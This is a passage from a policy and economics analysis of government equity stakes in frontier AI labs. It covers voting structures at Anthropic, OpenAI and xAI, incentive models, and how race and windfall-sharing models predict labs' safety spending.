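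Differences in computing power don't explain everything, however, because some public and private developers have trained models with similar amounts of it. By a standard rule of thumb, a training run takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a piece of text) and *D* is the number of tokens it learns from. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations.

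| Model | Who paid | Released | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | Abu Dhabi's government | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | A private hedge fund | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |

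DeepSeek used the least computing power in its final run, yet its model was by far the best of the three and rivalled the leading American models of late 2024. Apertus came out nine months later and was weaker, though it used nearly twice as much computing power. All three runs fall below the 10^25 operations at which the Sanders bill starts to count a model, so they are small by the standards of American labs.

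The table is not enough to conclude that private owners get more from each chip, although the studies of state-owned companies found that they get more from research money. It leaves out the experiments that came before each final run, and High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the American restrictions began. Falcon 180B is also more than a year older than DeepSeek-V3, and methods improved quickly in between. The Swiss team accepted limits on its data that a commercial lab would not have chosen, but a private foundation with the same aims might have produced much the same model.

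Labs with different owners also differ in talent. American labs can offer researchers stock that may be worth millions, which a public university can't. DeepSeek recruited many of its staff straight from China's best universities, which are public, and gave them a great deal of freedom. If a state-run lab did worse because it couldn't pay or attract such people, that would be a drawback of state ownership, but if the country had few of them, any owner would have had the same trouble.

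The evidence is strongest on minority stakes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Zhipu all took money from state investors and stayed among their countries' leading labs, so a state shareholder does not by itself keep a lab from the frontier. These investors paid for their shares and mostly did not interfere with the companies. The labs that governments control or fund directly have done worse, but none of those described here had computing power close to that of a leading American lab. The effect of state ownership can't be separated from the effect of limited computing power until a government gives a lab it controls that much computing power.

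## How would a government shareholder change a lab's investment decisions?

If the American government took shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, it would own part of a lab that already has the computing power the Swiss and Abu Dhabi projects lacked. Its influence over how the lab spent its money would depend first on whether it could outvote other shareholders.

### Votes at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

Anthropic has five classes of stock. The table follows the descriptions in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

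| Class | Who holds it | Share of the company's value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Founders, investors and the public | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
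| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A few limited matters |

The trust has five seats for people with no financial interest in the company. The founders' share elects the remaining directors, and new stock cannot dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the founders are probably the strongest single group.

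A 5% stake would change none of this. The 5% that Anthropic pledged to its own public benefit fund is in non-voting Class N shares. If the government instead received 5% in Class A shares, it would have less than 4% of the general vote, and the founders could still outvote all other shareholders combined.

The Sanders bill would have a very different effect, because it requires a company to issue the Treasury matching shares in every class of stock. Anthropic would have to issue the Treasury a second Class F share and a second Class T share, even if its charter allowed only one of each. The filing gives Class F as a whole 50.1% of the general vote, so the founders and the Treasury would presumably have 25.05% each. With half of the Class A votes, the Treasury would then have exactly half of the general vote.

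The trust and the Treasury would also have to agree on the directors whom Class T elects. Under Delaware law, directors normally stay in office until shareholders elect successors, so a deadlock would leave the existing majority in place. If the bill took only half of Classes A and N, the Treasury would have about a quarter of the general vote and no say over most of the board. Much of its power would therefore come from two shares with no financial value.

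At OpenAI, the nonprofit Foundation controls the board through a special share, confusingly also called Class N. Bracy (2026) notes in a critical article, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, that the Foundation would keep this control even if it sold its entire 26% stake. Donating 5% in ordinary stock would not affect this control, but the Sanders bill would give the Treasury a matching special share.

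xAI belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceX. According to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026), Musk owns about 42% of SpaceX's value but has more than 80% of the votes, because shares held by insiders carry ten votes each. A government with 5% of SpaceX in ordinary shares would have about 1% of the votes.

Besides voting its shares, a government can influence these companies by buying from them, regulating them and licensing their exports. In 2025 the administration obtained 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from AI chip sales in China in return for export licences (Fortune, 2025), although it owned no shares in either company. A small passive stake might add little to the influence the government already has.

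### Directors with public goals

If the government held half the votes, its aims would matter to the lab's investment decisions. In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny analysed how state control affects a manager's incentive to come up with new ideas, using prisons as their main example.

In their model, the government pays for a service, and its manager can work on two kinds of idea that are too unpredictable to write into a contract. Effort *e* goes into cutting costs, which saves *c*(*e*) but lowers quality by *b*(*e*), and effort *i* goes into quality improvements worth *β*(*i*). A private owner-manager can cut costs without permission, but has to bargain with the government for extra payment for better quality, and gets half of its value. A manager employed by the state needs permission for both, and has a weaker bargaining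 position because the state could replace the manager and still use part of the idea. The parameter *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the idea that would be lost with the manager.

| | What the decision-maker maximises |
|---|---|
| Society | *c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*) − *e* − *i* |
| Private owner-manager | *c*(*e*) + ½*β*(*i*) − *e* − *i* |
| Manager employed by the state | (*λ*/2)[*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*)] − *e* − *i* |

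Suppose an idea would improve quality by $100 million. The private manager gains $50 million from it, but if *λ* is 0.4, the state's manager gains only $20 million and so has less reason to look for it. Suppose another idea would save $100 million but reduce quality by $150 million. The private manager goes ahead because he keeps the whole saving. The state's manager gains nothing by proposing it, because the government would refuse.

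State control weakens the drive to cut costs and the drive to innovate. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny concluded that it works best where cutting costs can do serious damage that a contract can't prevent, and where innovation matters little. They thought the case for state control was strong for the armed forces and weak for rubbish collection and weapons production.

Frontier research resembles the quality improvements in this model, so the model predicts less of it under state control. The difference between private and state control may be larger for an AI lab than for a prison, because a private lab sells to millions of customers and can raise its price without the government's agreement. The model's argument for state control depends on how much hidden harm private labs would do, which is mainly a safety question.

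The model gives control to one side or the other, while the Sanders bill would split it. Hart and John Moore considered split control in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990) and found that giving two parties a veto over the same asset usually weakens incentives, because anyone with a good idea has to share the gains with both. At a lab, a team that wanted a very large training run might have to persuade private directors that it would be profitable and public directors that it would serve the bill's goals.

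Those goals could conflict with rapid growth. A director concerned about "financial solvency" might object to computing commitments as large as Anthropic's, and one concerned about the environment might oppose a gas-powered data centre. The U.S. Senate bill overrides even a public benefit corporation's duty to balance different interests. It also protects the whole board from legal challenge for acting on the public directors' goals. The American Action Forum expects some private directors to change their positions too, for fear of government retaliation.

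A lab's board approves budgets, share issues and the biggest contracts, but rarely chooses individual experiments. Directors appointed by the government could therefore slow research that needed a new data centre much more easily than research that used existing machines. With half the votes, they could block the data centre but could not force the lab to spend the money on something else.

### Paying researchers in shares

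AI labs pay their researchers largely in stock. The *Wall Street Journal* reported at the end of 2025 that stock awards at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A public stake would affect the awards staff already have and the cost of new ones.

Suppose a lab has 100 million shares and has promised its staff another 5 million, which would be 4.8% of the resulting 105 million. The Sanders bill would require the lab to issue 100 million shares to the Treasury, and another 5 million when the staff received theirs. The staff would then own 5 million of 210 million shares, or 2.4%.

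To restore their 4.8% stake, the lab would have to promise them about 10.5 million shares instead of 5 million, which would lower the other private owners' stake from 47.6% to 45.2%. A single 5% donation would be much easier to offset, because it would reduce the value of existing awards by 5% and leave the cost of later ones unchanged.

A lab might try to avoid the matching rule by buying back old shares and giving them to its staff. The bill prevents this by treating any share that staff receive under an award as newly issued. But the bill's definition of equity leaves out debt, and it also does not seem to cover phantom stock, a promise to pay staff the value of a share in cash. Like ordinary awards, phantom stock can depend on staying at the company for several years.

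Phantom stock would also cost private owners only half as much as real shares, because the Treasury, as a shareholder, would bear half of any cash payment. But the Treasury could write regulations to close this gap, and the lab would need cash when the payment came due.

Anthropic could afford to pay more of its staff in cash. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had received $91.6 billion from its public offering, before costs, including money from additional shares bought by the underwriters. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid about $26 billion more for non-voting stock. A lab that was still losing money and had not raised this much would find it harder to keep its staff.

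### Borrowing with the state as an owner

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies with private shareholders and federal charters, borrowed cheaply for decades because lenders expected the government to rescue them. In 2001 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that this lowered their borrowing costs by about 0.4 percentage points. A lab with the same advantage would save $400 million a year on $100 billion of debt, which would be useful but small compared with the cost of the data centres.

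Lenders to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac correctly expected the government to rescue the two companies. It had made no formal promise to support them, but it took control of both in 2008 and put in about $190 billion. Congress could likewise save a lab with money from outside the fund, despite the Sanders bill's ban on rescues.

A company can keep investing in research after a government rescue. During the financial crisis, the US government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for a stake of roughly 60%, and it lost about $10 billion when it sold its shares, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). GM's research spending rose from about $7 billion in 2010 to $8.1 billion in 2011, while the Treasury was still its largest shareholder. Car sales were also recovering, so the government's stake may have had little to do with the increase.

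Shareholders have no such protection and may demand a higher return if they expect political interference. A state stake could therefore make a lab's borrowing cheaper and its equity more expensive. The lab would save mostly on data centres and pay more to fund riskier research.

### One owner in every lab

The bill would also make the same fund a half-owner of several rival labs, which economists call common ownership. Common ownership can reduce research, because a lab that wins customers from its rivals is partly taking money from its own shareholders. It can also increase research, because those shareholders benefit when the rivals learn from the lab's discoveries.

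The weight managers would give to rivals' profits depends on their owners' holdings and votes in each company. Suppose every lab has two owners, the public fund with a fraction *s* and a private owner with no interest in the other labs. In a standard model from Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop (2000), managers weight each owner's interests by that owner's votes, so rivals' profits count for nothing if the fund never uses its votes. If votes match holdings, each dollar of a rival's profit counts as *s*²/(*s*² + (1 − *s*)²) dollars of the lab's own, which is 50 cents for a 50% stake and about 0.3 cents for a 5% stake.

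The next table applies these weights to two projects that each cost $10 billion. The first produces ideas that other labs can use. The second brings a product to market before the lab's rivals do and takes their customers. The last two columns show the lab's gain plus the weighted effect on its rivals.

| Project | Return to the lab | Effect on rivals' profits | Gain with no common owner or a 5% one | Gain with a 50% common owner |
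|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research that others can use | $9 billion | +$3 billion | −$1 billion | +$0.5 billion |
| A race to launch first | $14 billion | −$10 billion | About +$4 billion | −$1 billion |

With a 50% common owner, the labs would choose the first project and drop the second. *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (2019), by Ángel López and Xavier Vives, shows when each effect dominates. In its model, companies spend on research to lower their own costs, but some of what they learn spreads to rivals and lowers their costs too. If little knowledge spreads, more common ownership reduces both research and output. If a moderate amount spreads, research rises but output falls, so customers may be worse off. Both rise only if a great deal spreads.

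Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Martin Schmalz found a similar pattern among American listed companies in *Innovation: The Bright Side of Common Ownership?* They measured how closely companies' products competed and how similar their technologies were, which indicates how easily one company could use another's discoveries. Common ownership was associated with more innovation where companies had similar technologies but different products, and with less where competition for customers dominated. These are only associations, and economists still dispute whether managers pay attention to their shareholders' other investments.

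AI labs sell very similar products, but they also hire each other's staff and quickly copy methods that work, so the theory doesn't settle whether a common owner would increase or reduce their research. It more clearly predicts that a common owner would shift money from races to launch similar products to work that helps every lab. Some investors already own parts of several labs. Microsoft, for example, holds shares in OpenAI and non-voting shares in Anthropic. The labs still compete fiercely, as the theory would predict when the common owner has few or no votes.

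American Action Forum objects that public representatives with the same goals would vote similarly at every company, and doubts that anyone could enforce the bill's ban on coordinating competitors. It cites Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law that generally prohibits one person from serving as a director of two competing companies. Index funds routinely own shares in competitors, so the group goes too far in calling common ownership itself generally illegal. But half the votes and a block of directors at each rival would give the public fund far more influence than an index fund has.

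Ordinary antitrust law might not provide much protection either. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that companies could not sue the US Postal Service under antitrust law because it was part of the government. The bill's own ban could matter more. The commission would probably violate it by voting against a project because the project would hurt another lab, but votes like that are what make common ownership useful against wasteful races.

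### Intel and U.S. Steel since 2025

The Trump administration has taken stakes in more than a dozen companies. The largest technology company among them is Intel, which designs and makes advanced chips. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* lists the administration's methods, which include converting federal loans into shares and using laws on defence production and chip subsidies.

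In August 2025 the government agreed to take 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion (Chowdhry, 2025, *Intel*). The deal made the government Intel's largest shareholder, according to S&P Global. The shares had closed at $24.80 on the day of the announcement, so the government paid about $1.9 billion less than the market price.

The government bought its Intel stock with grant money it had already awarded to the company but not yet paid. Intel gave up stock for funds it might have received anyway, but it got much of the cash sooner and no longer had to meet some of the grants' conditions. Existing shareholders got something for the new shares, but less than they would have from an ordinary sale.

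The US government's 10% stake in Intel is formally passive. OPB quotes Intel's statement that the government gets no board seat or special right to information, and must vote with the board on most matters. But TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* reports that Intel warned investors in a filing that such a large holding reduces other shareholders' voting power and may limit future transactions that would benefit them.

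The government's deal with Intel includes a warrant that discourages the company from giving up control of its foundry business, which makes chips. The warrant lets the government buy up to 5% more of Intel at $20 a share within five years, but only if Intel's stake in the foundry falls below 51%. At Intel's share price at the end of 2025, about $37, giving up control would have cost the other shareholders roughly $4 billion. A month before the deal, Intel had warned that it might stop developing its next generation of chipmaking technology if it couldn't find a major outside customer. The warrant gives Intel a reason to keep the factories that would use such technology, without the government having to vote its shares.

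Intel still attracted private investment after the government bought its stake. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of Intel shares at $23.28 each, more than the government had paid. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the administration had played no part in the deal, though Nvidia depended on the government for export licences.

Intel's research spending fell from $16.5 billion in 2024 to about $13.8 billion in 2025. The government's stake does not explain the fall, because Intel had announced large cuts in spending and staff several months before the government became a shareholder. The government also held its stake for only four months of 2025, which is too short a time to affect a research programme that takes years.

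The clearest political pressure on Intel came before the government owned any of its shares. On 7 August 2025, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in China. Tan met Trump a few days later and kept his job, and the share deal followed within two weeks.

The government has intervened more openly at U.S. Steel. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, the administration demanded a golden share and the right to name a director. The golden share lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, reducing about $11 billion of promised investment or closing some plants.

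In September 2025, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but keep paying the workers there. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company's chief executive that Trump would use the government's golden share to block the plan. The company reversed its decision.

The government used its golden share in U.S. Steel to keep work going at an existing plant, without a majority stake or a new law. A similar share in an AI lab could protect research if it covered cuts to the research budget. But the government could also use it to keep money in a data centre or office that the lab no longer needed, because voters easily notice closures.

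### Arm's-length funds in Norway and Canada

Norway and Canada have tried to keep politicians out of investment decisions. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the country's oil revenue in thousands of foreign companies and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The finance ministry sets the fund's general strategy, and a division of the central bank manages the investments. The fund may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any company.

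Fortune (2026) asks who would decide which companies an American fund invested in. Norway's fund largely follows a broad market index, so a minister has little opportunity to favour one company. The fund publishes its votes before shareholder meetings and sometimes opposes management, but its holdings are so small that it rarely decides the result. In November 2025, for example, it voted against Musk's $1 trillion pay package at Tesla, which passed with more than three-quarters of the votes.

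Canadian law gives CPP Investments, the country's main public pension investor, the single financial goal of seeking the maximum return without undue risk of loss. The federal government can't change this goal alone, because amendments need the consent of two-thirds of the provinces, which together have two-thirds of the population.

Some evidence suggests that investors of this type help research. Philippe Aghion, John Van Reenen and Luigi Zingales found in *Innovation and Institutional Ownership* (2013) that American companies produced more highly cited patents when institutions such as pension funds owned more of their stock. Chief executives at these companies were also less likely to lose their jobs after profits fell, which may have made them more willing to take risks. The study covered institutions in general, most of them private.

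The Sanders bill borrows some of these protections. Its commissioners would serve fixed terms and would have to publish their votes every quarter and a report on their representatives' work every year. But the bill gives them five goals that can conflict and doesn't rank them. The commissioners could justify almost any decision about a lab's research under one of these goals, so it would be hard to show that they had put politics first. Canada's fund managers, by contrast, can refuse a minister's request by pointing out that it would lower returns.

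In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended the ethical rules under which the country's sovereign wealth fund excludes companies, after the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that they might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the largest American technology companies. The government holds its 67% stake in the oil company Equinor directly, not through the fund. Norway's limits on the fund are designed for small stakes in many companies, and a fund that owned half of every American AI lab would far exceed them.

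## Would sharing the gains make labs spend more on safety?

A lab can make a disaster less likely by spending more on testing, security and research into how its models behave. Its owners will pay for this as long as each extra dollar saves them at least a dollar. But a disaster would also hurt people outside the company, and owners who ignore those people will spend too little.

Suppose a lab spends *x* on safety, which leaves a chance *p*(*x*) of a disaster. The disaster would cost the owners *L* in lawsuits, lost sales and a lower share price. Their expected total cost is *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, which they minimise by spending until −*p*′(*x*)*L* = 1, when the last dollar spent reduces expected losses by one dollar.

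If the public receives a passive stake of fraction *s*, the private owners pay (1 − *s*) of the cost of safety and bear the same share of the loss. They minimise (1 − *s*)[*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*], so the best *x* is the same as before. An owner who votes on the public's behalf would also count the harm to outsiders, *H*, and would spend until −*p*′(*x*)(*L* + *H*) = 1.

Suppose $1 billion of safety spending cuts the chance of a disaster to 10%, and each doubling of that spending halves the chance again. A disaster would cost the owners $40 billion and everyone else $320 billion.

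| Who decides | Safety spending | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Private owners, with or without a passive public holder | $2 billion | 5% |
| Private owners who sell new shares to pay for safety and must give the Treasury an equal number | $1.4 billion | 7.1% |
| Private and public directors who compromise by counting half the harm to outsiders | $4.5 billion | 2.2% |
| A public owner in full control | $6 billion | 1.7% |

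The matching rule in the Sanders bill could thus make a lab less safe if its public directors stayed passive. As with any other project funded by new shares, the private owners would pay for safety work only if each dollar spent saved two. Active public directors would push for more safety spending. With half the votes, they could not order the lab to spend $6 billion, but they could refuse to approve its budget until the private directors agreed to spend more.

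Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so *L* has an upper limit and *H* does not. The difference between what private owners and the public would spend on safety is therefore largest for the worst disasters.

### Would a public owner always be more careful?

A public owner would also count a product's benefits to its customers, which is a reason to release it sooner. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares the release decision that is best for a single firm with the one that is best for society. Suppose a safe model would bring the firm $10 billion in profit and its customers $30 billion in benefits, while an unsafe one would cost the firm $40 billion and society $360 billion in total. On average, the firm gains from releasing the model if the chance that it is unsafe is below 20%, but society gains only if that chance is below 10%.

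If the total harm were $80 billion instead, society would gain from a release at any chance of harm below 33%, and a public owner would want to release sooner than a private one. Choi and colleagues show that the two owners agree when the ratio of total harm to the firm's own loss equals the ratio of total benefit to its profit. The same condition applies when the firm can delay the release to test the model first.

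If innovators keep about 2.2% of the benefit from their innovations, as Nordhaus estimates, the total benefit is about 45 times the profit. A disaster that cost the firm $40 billion would then have to cost society more than $1.8 trillion to make a public owner more cautious than a private one. A public owner might therefore be more willing than private owners to release a model that could cause ordinary accidents, but less willing to release one that could kill millions of people.

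### A race between labs

A lab with rivals has another reason to neglect safety, because careful work takes time and a rival may finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this. Each lab has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows the lab down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the lab with the highest score builds a very powerful AI first. The winning lab's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

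A lab values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity". A lab with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a lab with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every lab knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can raise its safety until these two values are equal, which happens when *s* = Δ/*e*. If its lead is at least *e*, it can be completely safe.

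With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the winner's safety is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the race ends in disaster three times out of four.

More labs usually make the race more dangerous, because the two best are likely to be closer together. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that giving labs more information about capabilities can increase the risk. A lab that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners on safety. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 0.8, the average risk with two labs is 69% when neither lab knows any capabilities, including its own, and 79% when each knows both.

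### Sharing the prize

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds profit sharing to this model. The winner pledges a fraction *τ* of the prize to good causes, as under the Windfall Clause. The number *w* measures how bad the labs think this use of the money is. It is 0 if they value giving the money away as much as keeping it, and 1 if they think giving it away does no more good than a disaster.

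The winner's payoff falls from *s* to (1 − *τw*)*s*. A loser receives [(1 − *τ*)(1 − *e*) + *τ*(1 − *w*)]*s*, because it dislikes what its rival keeps but may approve of what goes to good causes. The pledge therefore makes losing less bad relative to winning. This has the same effect as reducing enmity from *e* to *λe*, where *λ* = (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τw*), so the winner's safety rises from Δ/*e* to Δ/(*λe*), up to a maximum of 1.

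The table shows the results when the labs pledge half the prize, with the lead still at 0.2 and enmity still at 0.8. Without a pledge, the winner's safety and its expected payoff are both 0.25.

| How bad labs think the shared use is (*w*) | *λ* | Winner's safety | Winner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.375 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

When *w* is 0 or 0.5, the winner does better with the pledge, because its better chance of avoiding a disaster is worth more than what it gives up. Bova and colleagues found that labs gain from pledges in a wide range of races and have the most to gain in the most dangerous ones. This partly answers the earlier worry that labs would have no reason to sign.

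A 5% stake would raise the winner's safety only from 0.25 to 0.26, even if *w* were 0. The labs would have to give up 75% of the prize to reach complete safety if *w* were 0, and 86% if *w* were 0.5.

The value of *w* also depends on who makes the decisions. A founder who wants AI to benefit everybody might put it near 0, and one who thinks governments waste money might put it much higher. An investor who cares only about returns gets almost nothing from money that goes to the public, so *w* is close to 1 and the pledge has no effect on safety. The result in the first row of the table therefore holds only if the people running the labs care what happens to the money after it leaves the company.

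### A flat share or a share of the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that labs care only about their own financial value. Each lab has a business worth *B* if no disaster happens, and competes for a prize worth Π, which it is more likely to win if it finishes early. Its payoff is proportional to Π*q* + *B*, where *q* is its chance of winning the prize.

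Gan does not discuss public stakes, but the formula implies that a passive stake would not change what labs choose. A fund that owned half of every lab would take half of Π and half of *B*, so every choice would be worth half as much and the best one would stay the same. A levy on the prize alone, however, would reduce the reward for speed. In the main example, three labs compete and the prize is worth three times each lab's *B*. If the prize shrinks by two-thirds, each lab cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to 8.4%, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 48.7%.

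These percentages are only illustrations. The starting risk of 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also reports results for 25%. Safety research stays at 5% of computing power in both cases, so the smaller prize makes the labs safer by slowing them down, which gives safety research more time. Whatever the exact numbers, a levy on extreme profits, like the one in the Windfall Clause, would weaken the race more than an ordinary stake that raised the same amount.

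Who receives the money also matters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals that each decide whether to deploy a powerful AI first. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whichever of them caused it, so its cost doesn't affect their choice between leading and following. Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each rival $1 trillion. They will deploy as soon as the AI is worth $125 billion, although together they would do better to wait until it is worth $625 billion.

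Tan shows that the leader would wait that long if it had to give the runner-up 40% of the gains. He presents the Windfall Clause as a way to do this, but the Clause would give the money to the public, which would leave a selfish runner-up no better off. In the same model, the public would have to take 80% of the gains to cause the same delay. If the public also paid 80% of the deployment cost, as it would through a passive stake, taking that share would cause no delay.

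### Votes in a race

A public stake with voting rights could change a race between labs even where a passive stake could not. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. The risk of disaster depends on how far the better firm's AI is ahead of safety research. Both firms race when that risk is low, but when it is high they pause until safety research catches up, even without an agreement. At risk levels in between, either racing or pausing can last.

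This result is more hopeful than Tan's because a firm in this model can reduce the danger by slowing down. Both firms care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if they also counted losses to society. Public directors at both firms could lead them to count those losses.

Transparency helps in this model, although Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite in their older one. A firm that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break an informal truce. In the older model, labs choose their level of safety once and cannot respond later, so knowing more about a rival only increases the pressure to cut safety.

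If directors made a lab spend more on safety, it might also speed up its research. Gan calculates that if every lab had to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs would raise capability research from 50% to 75%, because the work would be less dangerous at any given speed. Risk would still fall from 75% to 53.6%, but the faster research would cancel part of the benefit. Public directors would need a say over the pace of research as well as the safety budget.

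### If some rivals stay outside

Bova and colleagues assume that a pledge takes effect only once every competitor has signed, but an American law would not cover Chinese labs. Suppose the law takes a share *τ* of an American leader's gains and nothing from a Chinese runner-up. Repeating the earlier comparison gives the winner's safety as Δ/[*τw* + (1 − *τ*)*e*], where *w* is now how much the Chinese lab dislikes the American public's use of the money. If it dislikes that exactly as much as profits at the American lab, then *w* = *e* and the formula reduces to Δ/*e*, so taking half of the American lab's gains would not change safety.

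Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) is even more pessimistic. In his model, players compete through an activity that destroys them all if they take it past an unknown threshold. They all end up taking the same risk, even if some value the prize more than others. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of risk can persist, so shrinking the prize for every other lab would not help.

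In other models, one lab's restraint can lead its rivals to slow down. Gan finds that if one of three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the others cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. This achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a rule for all three would bring. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes another model, in which a company that convincingly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down too. A government-backed lab that put safety first could have a similar effect. A controlling public stake might make such a commitment more believable, since private owners could not easily reverse it.

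People may respond less calmly to the size of the prize than they do in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also reacted to what their opponents did. A lab that lost its lead might therefore neglect safety even if the public would take most of the winnings.

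### If a smaller prize changes who competes

In the profit-sharing model, each lab's capability is fixed in advance, and no lab has to raise money. But a levy that discouraged investors could slow the leader more than its rivals. If the leader's advantage shrank from 0.2 to 0.1, the winner's safety would be 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 even with half the prize pledged and *w* at 0, so the smaller lead would cancel the whole benefit of the pledge.

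A smaller prize might also keep new labs out. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) suggests this would help, because dividing the same resources among more firms makes them spend more on speed and less on safety. In Polborn's earlier model, however, additional players make everyone less reckless. The results differ largely because the models represent danger differently. In the 2026 model firms divide a budget between speed and safety, while in the earlier one they push towards a threshold that nobody can see.

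Taking money away from labs can also hurt safety directly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms there are. When there are few, extra resources can make the race safer, because firms spend part of the money on safety. In that case, a levy that cut every lab's budget could make the race slower but more dangerous.

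### If safety does not slow a lab down

The race model also assumes that every improvement in safety slows a lab down. But some safety work makes products better. Researchers developed a way to train models on people's ratings of their answers, partly for safety, and it helped turn language models into useful chatbots. A lab has reason to do such work even in a close race, and a smaller prize gives it no additional reason.

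The model can allow for this by having each unit of safety reduce speed by only *a* units. The winner's safety is then Δ/(*ae*). If *a* is 0.5, safety rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Research that halved the speed lost to each unit of safety would therefore raise safety as much as a 50% levy does when *w* is 0, the most favourable assumption, and its effect would not depend on what labs thought of the government.

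### When the chief executive directs the money

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that pledges to share profits could make the race worse. Suppose a founder who runs a lab owns 10% of it, and the lab pledges half its profits. The founder's own share falls from 10% to 5% of profits, but a founder who also chooses where the pledged money goes controls 55% in total. Someone with strong political or philanthropic aims might prefer that control to personal wealth, and would then have more reason to win.

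A pledge would give rivals more reason to fear losing. Many chief executives have money in the stock market and would gain a little from a competitor's success, but a pledge takes some of those gains from shareholders and lets the competitor spend them. Suppose each chief executive in the race model values money they direct as much as profit, but thinks a rival's spending would be as bad as a disaster. Pledging half the prize then lowers the winner's safety from 0.25 to 0.22.

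Readers of *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* replied that the original proposal would send the money to a trust outside the company's control. The critic answered that no company he knew of had set up such a trust, and that managers would probably have a lot of influence over its design. Another reader suggested board oversight, but the critic doubted it would help much because tech founders often have special voting shares or boards full of friends. He accepted that letting shareholders direct the money in proportion to their holdings would reduce the incentive to race, but said the pledge would then differ little from an ordinary dividend.

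The critic's solution was for all labs to name the same beneficiaries in advance. The money would then go to the same place whichever lab won, so winning would give a chief executive no extra power over it. His list of possible beneficiaries included the federal government and equal payments to all Americans, which is close to what the Sanders bill would do. The objection is therefore weak against a fund that the labs do not control. It applies more to a lab's own charity, such as the OpenAI Foundation, which shared nearly all its directors with the company when the restructuring closed.

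## Have publicly owned operators of hazardous technology been safer?

The best American comparison found that publicly owned power plants and water utilities had slightly worse safety records than private ones. We would expect the opposite if public owners take harm to outsiders into account, as the economic models assume. The comparison covers breaches of the rules, because disasters are too rare to compare statistically.

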